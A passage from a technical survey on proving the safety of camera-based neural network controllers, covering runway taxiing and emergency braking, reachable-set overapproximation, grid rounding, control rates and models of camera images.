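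They find these steering limits by *branch and bound*. For the largest angle, a verifier first computes a provable upper limit on the network's output over the region. Running the network on a single point in the region gives an angle that the maximum must equal or exceed. If the two values are too far apart, the program splits the region in two and repeats the calculation for each half. It can discard any part whose upper limit is below an angle already found elsewhere. The search ends when the gap is small enough. Because the proof uses the provable limit, stopping early makes the result less precise but not wrong.

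The next step is to work out where the aircraft can go. A larger heading error or a larger steering angle always leads to a larger position and a larger heading error one step later, at least for the angles that occur here. The highest possible values therefore come from combining the upper ends of all ranges, and the lowest from combining the lower ends:

θ_min + (v/L)Δt tan φ_min ≤ θ′ ≤ θ_max + (v/L)Δt tan φ_max

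p_min + vΔt sin θ_min ≤ p′ ≤ p_max + vΔt sin θ_max

where θ′ and p′ are the new values. If the aircraft holds each steering angle for a second while the motion advances in steps of 0.05 s, these formulas apply twenty times in a row with the same limits on φ.

The aircraft that is 3 m from the centerline and pointing 2° away from it lies in the cell with p from 2.92 to 3.09 m and θ from 1.88° to 2.34°. With perfect perception, the steering angle in this cell would be between −3.32° and −2.99°. Suppose the variation in the images widens this range to −3.8° to −2.5°. After one second, the heading error lies between 1.88 − 3.81 = −1.93° and 2.34 − 2.50 = −0.16°. The position has grown by 0.01 to 0.10 m, so it lies between 2.93 and 3.19 m.

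This rectangle touches two columns and five rows of cells, so the cell has ten successors. The proof now treats every state in those ten cells as possible, including those outside the rectangle. In an example from Cai and colleagues, one cell has 18 successors after one step and 55 after two. The next section explains why the sets grow and how later methods slow the growth.

The verifier needs to run only once for each cell. The results form a table of the successors of all 16,384 cells, and both properties of the taxiing aircraft follow from this table without using the networks again.

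### Which starts keep the aircraft on the runway

To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program works backward from failure. It first marks every cell that extends beyond 10 m on either side. Then it marks every cell that has at least one marked successor, and repeats this until no new cells appear. If B_k is the set of marked cells after k rounds, the rule is

B_{k+1} = B_k ∪ {c : at least one successor of c is in B_k}

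The process must end because there are finitely many cells. A cell still unmarked at the end has no marked successors, since the rule would otherwise have marked it. The unmarked cells therefore form an invariant set within the runway, as long as the camera images are among those the generator can produce.

Katz and colleagues prove most of the runway safe in this way. The aircraft can start at almost any crosstrack position, as long as it points nearly along the runway. The undecided starts are near an edge with the nose pointing outward, and they are undecided for several reasons.

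Some of them really are unsafe, even with perfect perception. At one steering update per second, these make up about 4% of the states on the runway with heading errors up to 30°.

Other cells contain both safe and unsafe starts. One example is the cell with p from 9.80 to 9.97 m and θ from 4.7° to 5.2°. An aircraft with perfect perception gets no further than 9.92 m before it turns back if it starts at the cell's inner edge, but it can reach 10.09 m if it starts at the outer edge. The program has to mark the whole cell.

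In the remaining cells, either some generated image leads the aircraft off the runway, or the successor sets include states that the aircraft cannot reach. The marking does not distinguish between these cases. A simulation that leaves the runway would confirm the first case for its starting state, but even a hundred simulations that stay on the runway would not rule it out. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own tools at one steering update per second, they could prove 90% of the cells safe.

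### When the aircraft settles near the center

For the second property, the program works forward. It begins with all cells that overlap the starting region, from −10 to 10 m and from −10° to 10°, and replaces them with all of their successors. Then it does the same with the new set:

R_{k+1} = all successors of cells in R_k

Each step adds some states that the aircraft cannot reach, but the steering pulls the outer states inward. If the pull is stronger than the growth, the set shrinks until R_{k+1} equals R_k. Every successor of a cell in the set is then also in the set, so the set is invariant. In the 2021 version of the proof, the set stops shrinking after 16 seconds, when it covers a region around the centerline. The aircraft is therefore in that region after 16 seconds and stays there, whatever its starting state and however the latent variables change from one image to the next.

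Some of these aircraft temporarily leave the runway. One that starts at 10 m, pointing 10° outward, reaches about 10.36 m before it returns, even with perfect perception. The grid extends to 11 m, so the calculation can follow the aircraft out and back. Only the backward calculation rules out such starting states.

Later papers give different settling times for the same calculation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reprint a figure from the journal version that shows the set settling after 20 seconds, and it also settles after 20 seconds in their own rerun. Cai and colleagues reran the original method and found 22 seconds, with a final set of 661 cells, or 4% of the grid. None of these papers explains the difference between 16 and 22 seconds.

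The control period is probably not the cause. The 2021 version does not state its time step, but both later groups describe the original system as steering once a second, with the motion calculated in steps of 0.05 s. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute the small differences between their figure and the original to how each calculation handles the motion and bounds the network's output. The generator may also have changed. Katz's thesis slides compare a "current" generator with a "previous" one, and if the change came between the conference and journal versions, it would account for the increase from 16 to 20 seconds.

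The settling time is also very sensitive to small details, because the set has settled only when no cell changes any more. With perfect perception, an aircraft that starts 10 m from the centerline and parallel to it is still 0.24 m away after 16 seconds and 0.03 m away after 20. A cell is 0.17 m wide, so the last changes should occur at about this time, and slightly wider steering limits could delay them by a few steps. The size of the final region is a better measure of a proof's quality than the settling time. One of Cai and colleagues' tighter methods needs 26 seconds to settle, but its final region is much smaller.

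### How much of reality the generator covers

The proof applies to the real aircraft only if the generator can produce the images the camera will capture. Katz and colleagues propose a way to measure this.

For each training image, they look for the nearest image that the generator can produce and record the distance between the two. *Recall* is the share of training images for which this distance is below some threshold. Recall rises with the threshold until it reaches 100%. If the generator never produces tyre marks, for example, the training images with tyre marks will be far from every generated image, and recall will stay low until the threshold is large.

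People usually also evaluate image generators on precision, the share of generated images that resemble a real one, but precision matters much less for a safety proof. Unrealistic images give the proof more cases to cover and may make it fail, whereas a false guarantee can look true if there are real images that the generator cannot produce. Recall measures this second, more dangerous error and would reveal a mode collapse like the one in the first plain generator.

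Even with high recall, a large gap remains between the generated images and the real ones, partly because two images can be close together and lead to different steering. The attack by Julian and colleagues took the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of at most 0.028 per pixel. Changing all 128 pixels by that much gives a Euclidean distance of only 0.32. A real image at that distance from its nearest generated neighbour could be as harmful as an attack, and the proof would not cover it.

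One remedy is to prove the steering limits for every image within the recall distance of a generated one. The 128 pixels can then vary freely again, but only within a small range. Another is to bound how much a change of that size can alter the network's output and widen the steering limits by that amount. Both remedies enlarge the successor sets, which may make the proof fail.

The nearest generated image also has to belong to the right state. Suppose the camera takes a picture at p = 3 m, and the generator produces a very similar image only for p = 2 m. The proof for the cells around 3 m does not cover that generated image, so the match does not help there.

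A percentage also doesn't show where on the runway the unmatched images were taken. If 5% of the training images have no close match, they may be scattered across the runway, which would do little harm because the next images correct a single bad estimate. But they may also all come from the outer half metre on each side, which makes up 5% of a 20 m wide runway. The aircraft could then lack usable guidance near the edge, where it especially needs it.

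Finally, the training images represent only the conditions under which they were collected. Perfect recall on 10,000 simulator images from one 200 m stretch would not be evidence of recall on another runway, or on the same runway after rain. A later section covers newer camera surrogates and attempts to compare them with real cameras.

### From the runway to the lane

*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024), a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, applies the idea to cars. Ma first builds a complete driving system with a network that detects the lane and a steering controller trained by reinforcement learning. As in the taxiing proof, a generator then links the car's state to camera images so that existing verifiers can analyse the whole loop.

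The thesis adds certified training and a design with several controllers to the work of Katz and colleagues. Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective, so the network becomes easier to verify as it learns. Using several controllers instead of one gives stronger safety guarantees. In CARLA, Ma verified safety in various driving scenarios, and the car still followed its lane well.

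Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop the approach further in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. Their lane-following generator again produces greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels and has hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, but it has ten latent variables instead of two. They trained it on 20,000 CARLA images from several towns and conditions, with the car up to 0.8 m from the lane center and up to 0.15 radians (8.6°) off the lane's direction. In Ma and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the small generator was distilled from a convolutional one, as in the taxiing work.

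The controller starts as a copy of a conventional one. Further training penalises wide bounds on how far the car can stray over K steps. K increases during this training, which concentrates on the starting states that are hardest to verify. At each step, the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the steering for all latent values, and the car's equations of motion give the region the car can reach next. The car is safe for K steps if none of these regions extends past the permitted distance from the lane center.

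Ma and colleagues run this calculation from 2,000 randomly chosen starting states instead of dividing the state space into cells, so the guarantee is probabilistic. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the method guarantees only that at least 97% of starts are safe, with 95% confidence. For each start, however, the proof covers every sequence of generated images. The new training method gave clearly higher guaranteed probabilities than three earlier methods for training safe controllers. The team also adapted the generator to a real one-tenth-scale model car, using 400 hand-labelled photographs from a miniature city.

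They are also more explicit than Katz and colleagues about what the generator has to achieve. Let h(s, ω) be the real image from state s in environment ω, and g(s, z) the generated image for the same state with latent values z. Their assumption is that for every s and ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

Unlike recall, this condition requires the matching image to come from the same state, and it allows no exceptions. If the condition holds and the proof covers every image within ε of a generated one, the guarantee applies to the real camera. The argument is by induction. If the computed set contains every state the car can be in now, it also contains every state the car can be in after the next image, because the proof covers that image.

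To test the assumption, they took images that the generator had not seen in training and searched for the latent values that best reproduced each one. The average error fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. It also fell for runway images from X-Plane, which suggests that the two latent variables in the original taxiing proof don't capture all the variation in those images. The search may miss the best latent values, so the true errors could be smaller than measured. But a small average error does not establish the assumption, which has to hold for every image.

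The generator was trained on CARLA images taken within 0.8 m of the lane center, but the safety limit is 1.0 m. Wherever the computed region extends beyond 0.8 m, the proof relies on generated images from positions that the training data did not cover.

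## Why computed reachable sets grow too large, and how they are tightened

A reachability proof can fail for a safe vehicle because the computed set contains states the vehicle cannot reach. Cai and colleagues identify two sources of this overestimation in the taxiing proof. *One-step error* arises when the method calculates the states reachable from a single cell, and *multi-step error* arises when it rounds the result up to whole cells. Neither enlarges the set much in one step, but the errors build up because each step starts from the set that the previous one enlarged.

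### Losing the link between heading and steering

The taxiing proof bounds the steering angle for a whole cell and then adds it to the heading as if the two varied independently. In the earlier cell with p from 2.92 to 3.09 m and θ from 1.88° to 2.34°, perfect readings give steering angles between −3.32° and −2.99°. Over one second, the method combines the largest heading with the weakest steering to get 2.34 − 2.99 = −0.65°, and the smallest heading with the strongest steering to get 1.88 − 3.32 = −1.44°.

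Neither combination can occur. The steering law reacts to the heading, so an aircraft that points further outward also gets more steering. Inserting the law gives

θ′ ≈ θ − 0.74p − 0.44θ = 0.56θ − 0.74p

which is between −1.24° and −0.85° for this cell. The steering has narrowed the range of headings from 0.47° to 0.39°, while the method's calculation widens it to 0.8°. The feedback that should pull the set together has become an additional source of uncertainty.

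### Rounding up to whole cells

Even the exact range from −1.24° to −0.85° touches two rows of cells, so rounding widens it from 0.39° to 0.94°. How much this matters depends on how far the vehicle moves between roundings. Cai and colleagues show an extreme case with a second benchmark, an emergency braking system. Braking involves no steering or lateral deviation, but the rounding works the same way.

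A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and its state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. A network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second network sets the brakes from this estimate and the true speed, 20 times a second. The car has to stop before d reaches zero. The grid has 100 by 100 cells and covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, so each cell spans 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s.

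A car almost 60 m away is moving at 0.3 m/s. According to the constants that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model, it slows down by 2.53 m/s² even with the brakes off, so it stops within three steps, after travelling less than 3 cm.

The computed set, however, extends to the obstacle after a hundred steps of 0.05 s. In one step, the car moves 0.015 m. If it started at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it is now just inside the next cell, and the method has to treat that whole cell as reachable, including states 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. The car's speed has dropped to 0.17 m/s, but the lowest row covers all speeds from 0 to 0.3 m/s, so the method loses this decrease when it rounds to whole cells.

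The same happens at higher speeds. The car is certain to leave its row only if it loses 0.3 m/s in a single step, which takes a deceleration of 6 m/s². With gentler braking, the computed set always includes a car that has not slowed down. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations from each cell and found collisions from 3,463 cells. The one-step analysis could not prove any of the other 6,537 safe.

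### Composition and unrolling

They reduce one-step error through *composition*, which puts the equations of motion into the same calculation as the image generator and the controller. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, instead of bounding the steering first and losing the information about how it depends on the state.

The simplest way to do this is to add the motion equations to the network as a last layer. This worked for braking, where the equations are linear, but failed for taxiing because the heading equation contains a tangent. If α,β-CROWN's loose initial bounds on the steering angle extend past 90°, the tangent is unbounded, and the tool has no finite bound to refine.

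For taxiing, Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a verifier that analyses ReLU networks exactly. A ReLU is linear while its input keeps the same sign, so nnenum divides the input region into pieces in which no ReLU switches. The whole network is one linear formula in each piece, and the result is stored as a *star set*, which records which inputs lead to which outputs. The method then applies a linear approximation of the motion equations and adds a margin to cover the approximation error. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of ReLUs, which limits this approach to small networks.

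*Unrolling* reduces multi-step error by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and motion equations into one larger network, so the method rounds to cells only once every two or three control steps. The intermediate steps still need a separate check, since a vehicle could leave the runway and return between two roundings. Each copy has its own latent variables because the image variation may change between frames.

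For the taxiing cell that had 18 successors after one step and 55 after two, composition reduced these numbers to 13 and 40, and adding two-step unrolling reduced the second to 25. For the full set of starting states, the calculation settles in a set around the centerline that has 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and unrolling. The original set is 175% larger than the tightest one, so the reduction is 64%, not the 175% that Cai and colleagues state in their conclusion.

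All three methods prove that the aircraft settles near the center, so here the tighter sets only sharpen what the original method already proves. They make more difference under worse conditions. With cells twice as long and twice as high, and starts up to 9 m from the center, the original method and composition alone could not prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but two-step unrolling could. With a controller trained for less time, which returned to the center more slowly, the original method failed and both new ones succeeded. A strongly corrective controller can thus compensate for a loose analysis, because it shrinks the set faster than the rounding enlarges it.

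Unrolling more steps takes much more computing time. Analysing all taxiing cells took 51 machine-hours with one step and 3,955 with two, and Cai and colleagues did not attempt three. In the braking system, two-step unrolling proved 384 cells safe and three-step unrolling proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided.

### Why slower control was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues then let the braking controller act less often, at 10 and 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz. Less frequent control should make the car less safe, and it did. The number of cells with a simulated collision rose from 3,463 to 3,521 and then to 3,617. But the number of cells they could prove safe rose far more. The table below sorts their results by the time that passes between two roundings, which is the control period multiplied by the number of unrolled steps. (The appendix that gives these counts has the labels for 5 and 20 Hz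 the wrong way round.)

| Time between roundings | Control rate | Steps unrolled | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

The count depends almost entirely on the first column. Two steps at 20 Hz give nearly the same count as one step at 10 Hz, and two steps at 10 Hz nearly the same as one at 5 Hz. The jump between 0.10 and 0.15 s probably occurs because the car, with its brakes off, needs 0.12 s to lose 0.3 m/s, the height of one cell. The computed set therefore drops a row at every rounding if the roundings are more than 0.12 s apart, but if they are closer together it can drop a row only when the car is braking.

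The effect is just as strong for steering. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues repeated the taxiing proof at several control rates and could prove 90% of the cells safe at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. Cell size again explains the result at 100 Hz. Each row of cells covers 0.47° of heading. To turn that far in one step, the aircraft would need a steering angle of 39° at 100 Hz, whereas half a degree is enough at 1 Hz. With correct readings, the steering angle never exceeds about 21° anywhere on the grid. At 100 Hz, the computed set therefore always includes an aircraft that hasn't turned, which eventually rolls off the runway.

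So a designer who chose the control rate by the number of proved cells would pick the worse controller. The problem would be more serious for a car in its lane, because cars need frequent corrections. At 29 m/s and 20 frames per second, a car pointing 1° off the lane direction moves 2.5 cm sideways per frame, a small fraction of the 17 cm cells in the taxiing proof.

### Steering without a fixed control period

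ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the controller acts continuously. For each cell, they replace the generator and steering network with a linear formula for the steering angle, plus a margin for the formula's error. CORA, an existing tool for differential equations, then computes where the aircraft can go during a time step. The steering responds to the state throughout the step, and the method rounds to cells only at the end.

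The formula has to hold wherever the aircraft goes during the step, but the aircraft's path depends on the formula. The method therefore first estimates the region the aircraft will pass through, using simulations from the cell. It enlarges that region by a safety factor, fits the formula there and computes the reachable set. If the set extends outside the region, the method enlarges the region and repeats the fit and the computation.

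This proved 84% of the cells safe, more than the fixed-rate method at 10 Hz. But the margins come from observed differences between the formula and the network, so they need a separate proof that the network never exceeds them. Neither α,β-CROWN nor nnenum could prove or disprove this for about 80% of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. Most of the remaining cells passed, and in a few, the network exceeded the margin by around 5%. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened all margins by 10%, which reduced the safe share to 83%. The tools did no better on the new queries, so the safety result still depends on unproved margins for most of the grid.

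A continuous-time result also doesn't automatically hold for a camera that delivers separate frames. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify closed loops. One task is to prove that a neural network brings a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for another half second. Three tools proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse continuous control, and for that version it found a run that violates the requirement. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that real control rates fluctuate slightly, which neither kind of analysis covers.

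### Following each start separately

Akinwande and colleagues keep the braking controller at 20 Hz but stop rounding to the grid. They divide the starting states into the same 10,000 cells, then follow each cell separately as a box of distances and speeds that can have any size. A cell is safe if the highest speed in its box reaches zero before the lowest distance does. They allow 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, the time a car with its brakes off takes to stop from 30 m/s.

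Their procedure begins with the cheapest test and passes on only the cells that remain undecided:

1. *Falsification* simulates thousands of random starts and images from each cell. If one run ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. *Forward analysis* bounds the next distance and speed at every step. If the result is too loose, the procedure adjusts the linear bounds on each part of the network and divides the cell into as many as 36 smaller ones, or 144 in three difficult cases.
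3. *Symbolic analysis* bounds several steps at once, like the unrolling of Cai and colleagues.
4. *Backward analysis* starts from the collision and computes which states could lead to it.

The taxiing proof uses forward and backward analysis for separate questions, a division that the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) also describes. Combining them can save a lot of work. For example, a car at 3 m/s stops within 2 m even with its brakes off. Once forward analysis has shown that the car is slower than 3 m/s and still more than 2 m away, the proof is complete, so any later loosening of the forward bounds doesn't matter.

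The procedure decides every cell of the grayscale benchmark, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. It also decides more than 80% of the cells in a colour version, using a different image model. The table shows how many cells each analysis decided.

| Analysis | Grayscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Forward analysis with adjusted bounds and smaller cells | 551 | 156 |
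| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

Symbolic analysis makes almost no difference in Akinwande and colleagues' procedure, although unrolling greatly improved the results of Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why. The earlier table suggests that the reason may be rounding, since unrolling helped Cai and colleagues mainly by making rounding to the grid less frequent, and Akinwande and colleagues' procedure does not round to the grid.

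Backward analysis produces most of the proofs, and many of them may not need the camera. Since the car slows down by at least 2.53 m/s² whatever the network does, some starts are safe even if the network never brakes. Calculating the stopping distance for every cell gives about 3,775 such cells. Backward analysis decided almost exactly that many in the grayscale version, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved. The matching counts do not show that these are the same cells. But if they are, the earlier analysis at 20 Hz had not proved anything that depended on the network's output, and only the 2,762 proofs from forward and symbolic analysis do. In the colour version, backward analysis decided over 400 more cells than stopping distance can explain, so at least those proofs must have used the network's output.

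The grayscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them for the cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. The colour version has taken 550 GPU-hours so far, and all but three of its 1,825 undecided cells still have to be analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the complete benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error in the software.

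### Why attention layers remain costly

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. An attention layer uses the image to compute a weight for each part of it, then multiplies these weights by other values computed from the image. When the image is uncertain, both factors are uncertain, and simple linear bounds on their product are loose. A convolution multiplies the image only by fixed numbers, which linear bounds handle exactly.

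To measure the difference, they spent about 10 GPU-hours verifying each of three perception networks on the same block of cells. The convolutional network, with 98,000 parameters, yielded 120 proofs. An attention network of similar size yielded 55, and one of the original size, with 1.73 million parameters, yielded 10. This largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the other two.

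Cai and colleagues verified most of a colour system with attention layers, but only at 10 Hz. With three-step unrolling, they proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided, which took about 3,600 machine-hours.

### From braking to steering

These techniques do not depend on what the vehicle does, so steering proofs can also keep the link between state and control, avoid rounding, and combine forward with backward analysis. However, Akinwande and colleagues did not run their procedure on the taxiing aircraft, and two features of the braking problem make it easier than steering.

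First, a braking proof is complete once the car has stopped, so it only has to follow each start for 11.9 seconds. An aircraft on a runway or a car in its lane keeps moving, and a proof without a time limit needs an invariant set. The grid provides one with almost no extra work, whereas a procedure that follows boxes of any size has to show separately that a later box fits inside an earlier one.

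Second, the braking car slows down by itself, whereas a vehicle that points away from the centerline does not straighten without steering. Almost no state on a runway is safe for every possible steering command, so backward analysis from the runway's edge would have to rely on the network's output almost everywhere and could contribute a much smaller share of the proofs.

For controllers that read the state directly, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives a method for analyzing several steps together without a grid. It represents the whole run as one graph that contains a copy of the controller and the motion equations for every time step. The method passes linear bounds through the entire graph, which preserves the link between earlier and later states. Where the bounds are too loose, the algorithm either splits the range of a state variable or treats the two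 cases of a ReLU separately. The forward analysis of the braking system already uses parts of this method.

### Choosing where to split

Splitting cells into smaller ones tightens almost any analysis, but halving a cell in every dimension produces 4 cells when the model has two state variables and 16 when it has four. A realistic car model also needs speed, turning rate and steering angle, so where to split becomes important.

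Geng and colleagues, in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, distinguish two reasons why a cell may remain undecided. A *mixed* cell contains both safe and unsafe starts, so no analysis can settle it as a whole, and it is best split along the boundary between the two. A *loose* cell contains only safe or only unsafe starts, but the computed set is too large to show it, so the best split is the one that tightens the bounds most.

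To tell them apart, the method first simulates 1,000 runs and fits a Gaussian process that predicts how far each start is from violating the requirement. If the prediction changes sign within a cell, the method treats the cell as mixed and cuts it along the variable that changes the prediction most. Otherwise, it treats the cell as loose and tries out a cut in each variable. For each one, it simulates a run from the middle of both halves and adds up the differences between the controller's actions over all steps:

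S = Σ |u₁(t) − u₂(t)|

It then splits the cell along the variable with the largest S. If the two halves lead to very different actions, each half has a much narrower range of images and actions than the whole cell. A wrong prediction only wastes time, because each verdict still comes from a sound reachable set.

The action-guided rule helps most with variables that a single image does not show. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not how fast either is changing. The cart's velocity has little effect on whether the pole falls, so a rule based only on the safety boundary made only 6% of its cuts on that variable and left 63% of the starting set undecided. But the cart's velocity determines where the cart will be in later images. The action-guided rule made 34% of its cuts on velocity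 and left 8.18% of the set undecided after 800 seconds of computing. Halving every variable left 21.88% undecided.

The requirement covered only 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the rule is less effective on harder problems. In a braking task that also varied the brake strength and the basic deceleration, 55.55% of the starting set remained undecided, although every other rule did worse. A car's turning rate, like the cart's velocity, is not visible in a single image but affects the next ones, so the idea should be useful for steering.

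Geng and colleagues also measured how much each part of the system contributes to the excess width. For starting boxes with sides 1% as long as those of the full set, the image model and controller caused between 36% and 62% of it, depending on the task, and the motion equations caused the rest. For boxes with sides 10% as long, the share from the image model and controller rose to between 83% and 96%, so large boxes benefit most from tighter bounds on these two components. In the braking task, the tightest of four tools gave a range one third as wide as the default tool's, but took about 150 seconds per box instead of 2.

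### What standard tools can handle

Results from the ARCH-COMP competition suggest that these problems are still far from routine. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control system, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Every controller receives the system's state as numbers rather than camera images, and no network has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Within these limits, the tools can be fast. All four proved in under four seconds that the cruise control system keeps a safe distance for five seconds.

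The competition's version of CartPole updates its controller 50 times a second, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on it. Only CORA completed a proof, after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The competition's benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones.

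Even the small taxiing network, joined to its image generator, would be the largest and deepest network in the competition.

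## Other camera models and how well they match a real camera

The taxiing proof does not apply to a photograph that its generator cannot produce, and computing tighter reachable sets does not change that. Some researchers have replaced the adversarial generator with a calculation of the image from the geometry of the scene, and others with a different kind of network trained on recorded images.

### Drawing runway lines with network layers

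Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, build a camera model for landing rather than taxiing, without any training images. They reduce the scene to the two edges of a runway, which are straight lines 3,000 m long and 40 m apart. The image is 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

The camera is an ideal pinhole. A point x metres to the side and d metres ahead appears at the horizontal image position

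u = f·x/d + u₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and u₀ is the middle of the image. If f were 16, a point 3 m to the side would appear 2.4 pixels from the middle at a distance of 20 m and 1.2 pixels from it at 40 m. The division by d is a problem, because a ReLU network computes piecewise linear functions and x/d is not one. Santa Cruz and Shoukry get around this by changing the coordinates. They describe the aircraft's state by the image positions of the two ends of a runway line, (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), instead of by metres and degrees. The division then belongs to the conversion between the two descriptions, and the network doesn't have to perform it.

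The network still has to decide which pixels the line crosses. Each pixel is a square with four edges. The line crosses the edge from corner A to corner B if its two ends lie on opposite sides of that edge and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line. The sign of

O₁ = a₁(A_y − B_y) + b₁(B_x − A_x) + A_x B_y − A_y B_x

tells on which side of the edge the first end lies. The corners of a pixel are fixed, so this is a linear formula in a₁ and b₁, which a network layer can compute. The corresponding formula for a corner contains the product term a₁b₂ − b₁a₂, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply as a fifth input. To compare two signs, they use the expression |x + y| − |x| − |y|, which is zero if x and y have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The whole test therefore becomes a few layers with weights that follow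 from the positions of the pixels, and the layers can feed straight into the controller.

This takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. At 16 by 16 pixels, one line needs 17,408 ReLUs, while the complete taxiing network with its generator has 1,056. Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the layers produce the same images as the pinhole camera, but this can't be exactly right, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and a pixel in their camera jumps from 0 to 1. The images must differ at least in a thin band of states where a line is just entering or leaving a pixel.

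In their experiment, a controller with two layers of 128 neurons sets the pitch of an aircraft flying at 25 m/s. They divided the image coordinates into 4,096 cells and calculated how much the controller's output could vary within each cell before the aircraft might enter an unsafe region. A verifier then checked whether the output stays within that range. This averaged 76 seconds per cell, which would be about 86 hours for the whole grid; the paper reports times for 100 random cells and for the first 500. The network passed, but the safety check looked only 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, ahead. The modeled aircraft also could not move sideways, so the result does not concern lateral deviation.

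The same construction could draw a taxiway's centerline, but not tyre marks, shadows or a wet surface. Santa Cruz and Shoukry say their model leaves out image noise and curved shapes.

### Moving and blending the parts of a scene

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into parts and represents each with a picture and a mask instead of lines. The mask is 1 where the part covers the background and 0 elsewhere. The system's state determines how each part moves. In Acrobot, a standard test problem with a two-link arm, the first link rotates around a fixed point and the second rotates around the end of the first, so the second link's place in the image depends on both angles.

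With one part in front of a background, the value of each pixel is

pixel = (1 − α) · background + α · part

where α is the value of the moved mask at that pixel. With several parts, the formula applies to one after another, from back to front.

For a proof, the state is a range, such as an arm angle between 40° and 45°. The existing tool DeepG computes linear lower and upper bounds, as functions of the angle, on the mask and the part's brightness at every pixel. Suppose the background has the value 1, the arm has the value 0.2, and α at some pixel lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for all angles in the range. The pixel's value then lies between 0.52 and 0.76. Estornell and colleagues adapted the bounding method CROWN to start from DeepG's bounds and then bound the products in the blending formula, the controller's output and the next state. The bounds cover every image the formula can produce for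 the given states, so the reachable set is a true overapproximation for this camera model.

The method can handle colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers per image, compared with 128 in the taxiing proof. Bounding all images for one range of states took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 seconds for CartPole and 26 seconds for Acrobot. The reachable sets remained useful for several time steps but became looser over time. For Acrobot, they loosened fastest at the highest resolution. Each resolution had its own controller, so Estornell and colleagues cannot tell whether the larger images or that controller's behaviour caused this.

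The method requires someone to specify how every part of the scene moves. This is easy for these test problems, which are flat drawings seen from the side. It is harder for a road seen from a car, because the perspective changes as the car moves, which requires a more complicated transformation than sliding and turning, and because the shape of the next car or puddle is unknown in advance. The mathematical definition also allows changes in brightness and contrast, but the experiments only move the parts. Estornell and colleagues consider the method suitable for simulations and say real scenes would need further guarantees.

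Anyone can list what a geometric model covers. A proof with Santa Cruz and Shoukry's model, for example, covers two white lines on black ground, seen through a perfect pinhole. A learned model can generate scenes that nobody has a formula for, but it is much harder to find out what it leaves out.

### Learned models with and without latent variables

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, train a network that draws exactly one image for each state. They call it a deterministic world model because it has no latent variables. They train it on 10,000 pairs of a state and the matching image, and the training minimises

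weighted pixel error + λ · |C(drawn image) − C(true image)|²

where C is the controller's output and λ is 0.001. The pixel error gives more weight to dark pixels, because the important objects in their scenes are darker than the background. The second term is there because two images can look almost alike and still make the controller act differently. It penalises the difference that matters for the vehicle's path.

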